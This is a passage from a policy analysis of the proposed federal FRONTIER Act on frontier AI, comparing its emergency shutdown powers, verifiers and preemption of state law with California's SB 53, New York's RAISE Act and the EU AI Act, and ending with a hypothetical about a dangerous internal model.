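2. The company has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary must decide the matter within 30 days of the request.
3. If the secretary makes a full written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, a final order can follow. It lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it with a fresh finding.
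4. The company can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years. Rep. Ted Lieu's office has announced a separate House bill that would allow emergency shutdown orders and fines of up to $20 million a day.

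Under the FRONTIER Act, an under secretary of commerce appointed by the secretary would write the detailed rules and license the verifiers. This official could raise but not lower the thresholds that determine which companies and models the law covers. That seems backwards for the computing power threshold, since better algorithms make smaller training runs more dangerous over time.

Under the bill as introduced, the US attorney general could sue over breaches of the reporting and verification rules, and so could any state attorney general who opts in. Zvi Mowshowitz's objection that one under secretary would hold all the enforcement power is therefore too strong. The attorneys general could seek up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. But a federal lawsuit would freeze a state's lawsuit over the same violation. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan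 AI regulation bill* noted a similar provision in the June draft. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could file a weak case and let it drag on.

In return for the federal rules, the July bill would bar states from imposing their own rules on risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting, and from requiring companies to get a safety certificate before releasing a model. The June draft would have restricted state laws for three years, but the July bill's restrictions have no end date. The July bill also lacks the whistleblower protections listed in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison of the June draft with state laws. California's protections would probably survive, since whistleblowing is not among the subjects the bill bars states from regulating.

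In September 2026 the bill was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Trahan and Representative Don Beyer urged House leaders to act immediately (*Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). A day after that push was announced, Saxena reported that no AI bill from that summer had reached the House floor (*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Bills that have not passed will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

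Even if the bill passed quickly, companies would have a year to publish their frameworks, and the biggest would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one was licensed. The secretary could use the emergency power without such a delay, but would not have verifiers' reports to draw on in the first year.

### Would the bill replace one trusted person with another?

The sponsors mainly argue that companies need one set of rules. Scott Peters, a Democratic cosponsor, praised the bill's "clear, uniform" standards in a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The argument is reasonable, but California's and New York's laws are already so similar that a company can largely comply with both at once. A better argument for the bill is that it would add two things neither state has: a verifier with a legal right of access and an official who can stop a model.

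The Washington Examiner reported that critics of the June draft said it "blocks responsible state laws" and gives free rein to a handful of billionaires. The charge about billionaires does not fit the July bill well, since its emergency powers go far beyond anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. The charge about state laws is more serious, because if the federal rules were weak or the federal government did not enforce them, states could not write stronger ones on the same subjects until Congress changed the law.

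The worry about relying on one person is partly right. The bill has almost no checks on a secretary who wrongly does nothing, though it has many on one who wrongly stops a model, including the hearing, the time limits, the court and a duty to notify Congress within three days. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary could take no action. Under the bill, no other federal official, including the president, may restrict a model because of such a risk. If the secretary refused to act, the president could appoint a new one, but a president who prefers to let companies police themselves might accept the refusal.

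Still, either the chief executive or the secretary could stop a dangerous model, and the secretary would have information from the verifier as well as from the company. Congress could improve the bill by making a verifier's warning automatically trigger a short pause that the secretary could lift in writing, so that somebody would have to take responsibility for letting the model continue.

### A dangerous capability in an internal model

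The differences between these laws are easiest to see in a hypothetical case where nothing has gone wrong yet. A very large frontier company has offices in San Francisco and New York. On Monday 4 January 2027, its safety staff discover that a new model can break into well-defended computer systems without human help. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations, uses it to write code and run experiments, and has no plans to sell it. Nobody has been hurt, and the model has not escaped. The company sent California its most recent summary of internal risks on 31 December.

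The table assumes that the FRONTIER Act has passed and is fully in force, which could not really happen by that date.

| Law | What the company must report | Who could order it to stop | What the chief executive decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, to the Office of Emergency Services, by 31 March or on the company's own schedule | Nobody | Whether to keep using the model, and whether to tell the state early |
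| RAISE Act | The same kind of summary, to the Department of Financial Services, every three months or on an agreed schedule | Nobody | The same |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps nothing, if the company never puts the model on the EU market | The Commission, if the Act applies | Whether to tell the AI Office at all |
| FRONTIER Act | The same kind of summary, to the under secretary; the verifier reports separately | The secretary of commerce | Whether to stop before an order comes, and whether to tell the verifier before it asks |

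The discovery is not a critical safety incident under any of the American texts, so the 72-hour and 15-day deadlines do not apply. If the company follows the three-month schedule, California may not be told about the model until up to 86 days after the staff learn of it. The summary may also be brief, because the company decides how to describe the risk. It could say in one paragraph that its safeguards make a catastrophe unlikely. This would not break the rule against misleading statements if the company believed it in good faith and had reasonable grounds.

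The company's framework might require more. If the company promised in it to stop using such a model until better safeguards were ready, continuing to use it would violate SB 53, and the attorney general could sue once he found out. He would find out fastest if someone on the safety team told him. California's law protects that person if they reasonably believe the danger is specific and substantial. The team could tell him on the Monday afternoon, 86 days before the company has to send anything.

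Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier could learn of the discovery through its own access. It would have seven days to report once it decided that its earlier approval of the company's safeguards no longer held. If it saw an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the secretary of commerce within 72 hours. But the bill obliges the company to hand over what the verifier asks for, and a verifier that had not heard of the new test might not know to ask about it.

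Under the laws that apply in January 2027, no American official could use any of these powers to make the company switch the model off. Its board could do so if somebody told the directors. Otherwise the chief executive could leave the model running until the end of March and would have to justify that only to his own staff.
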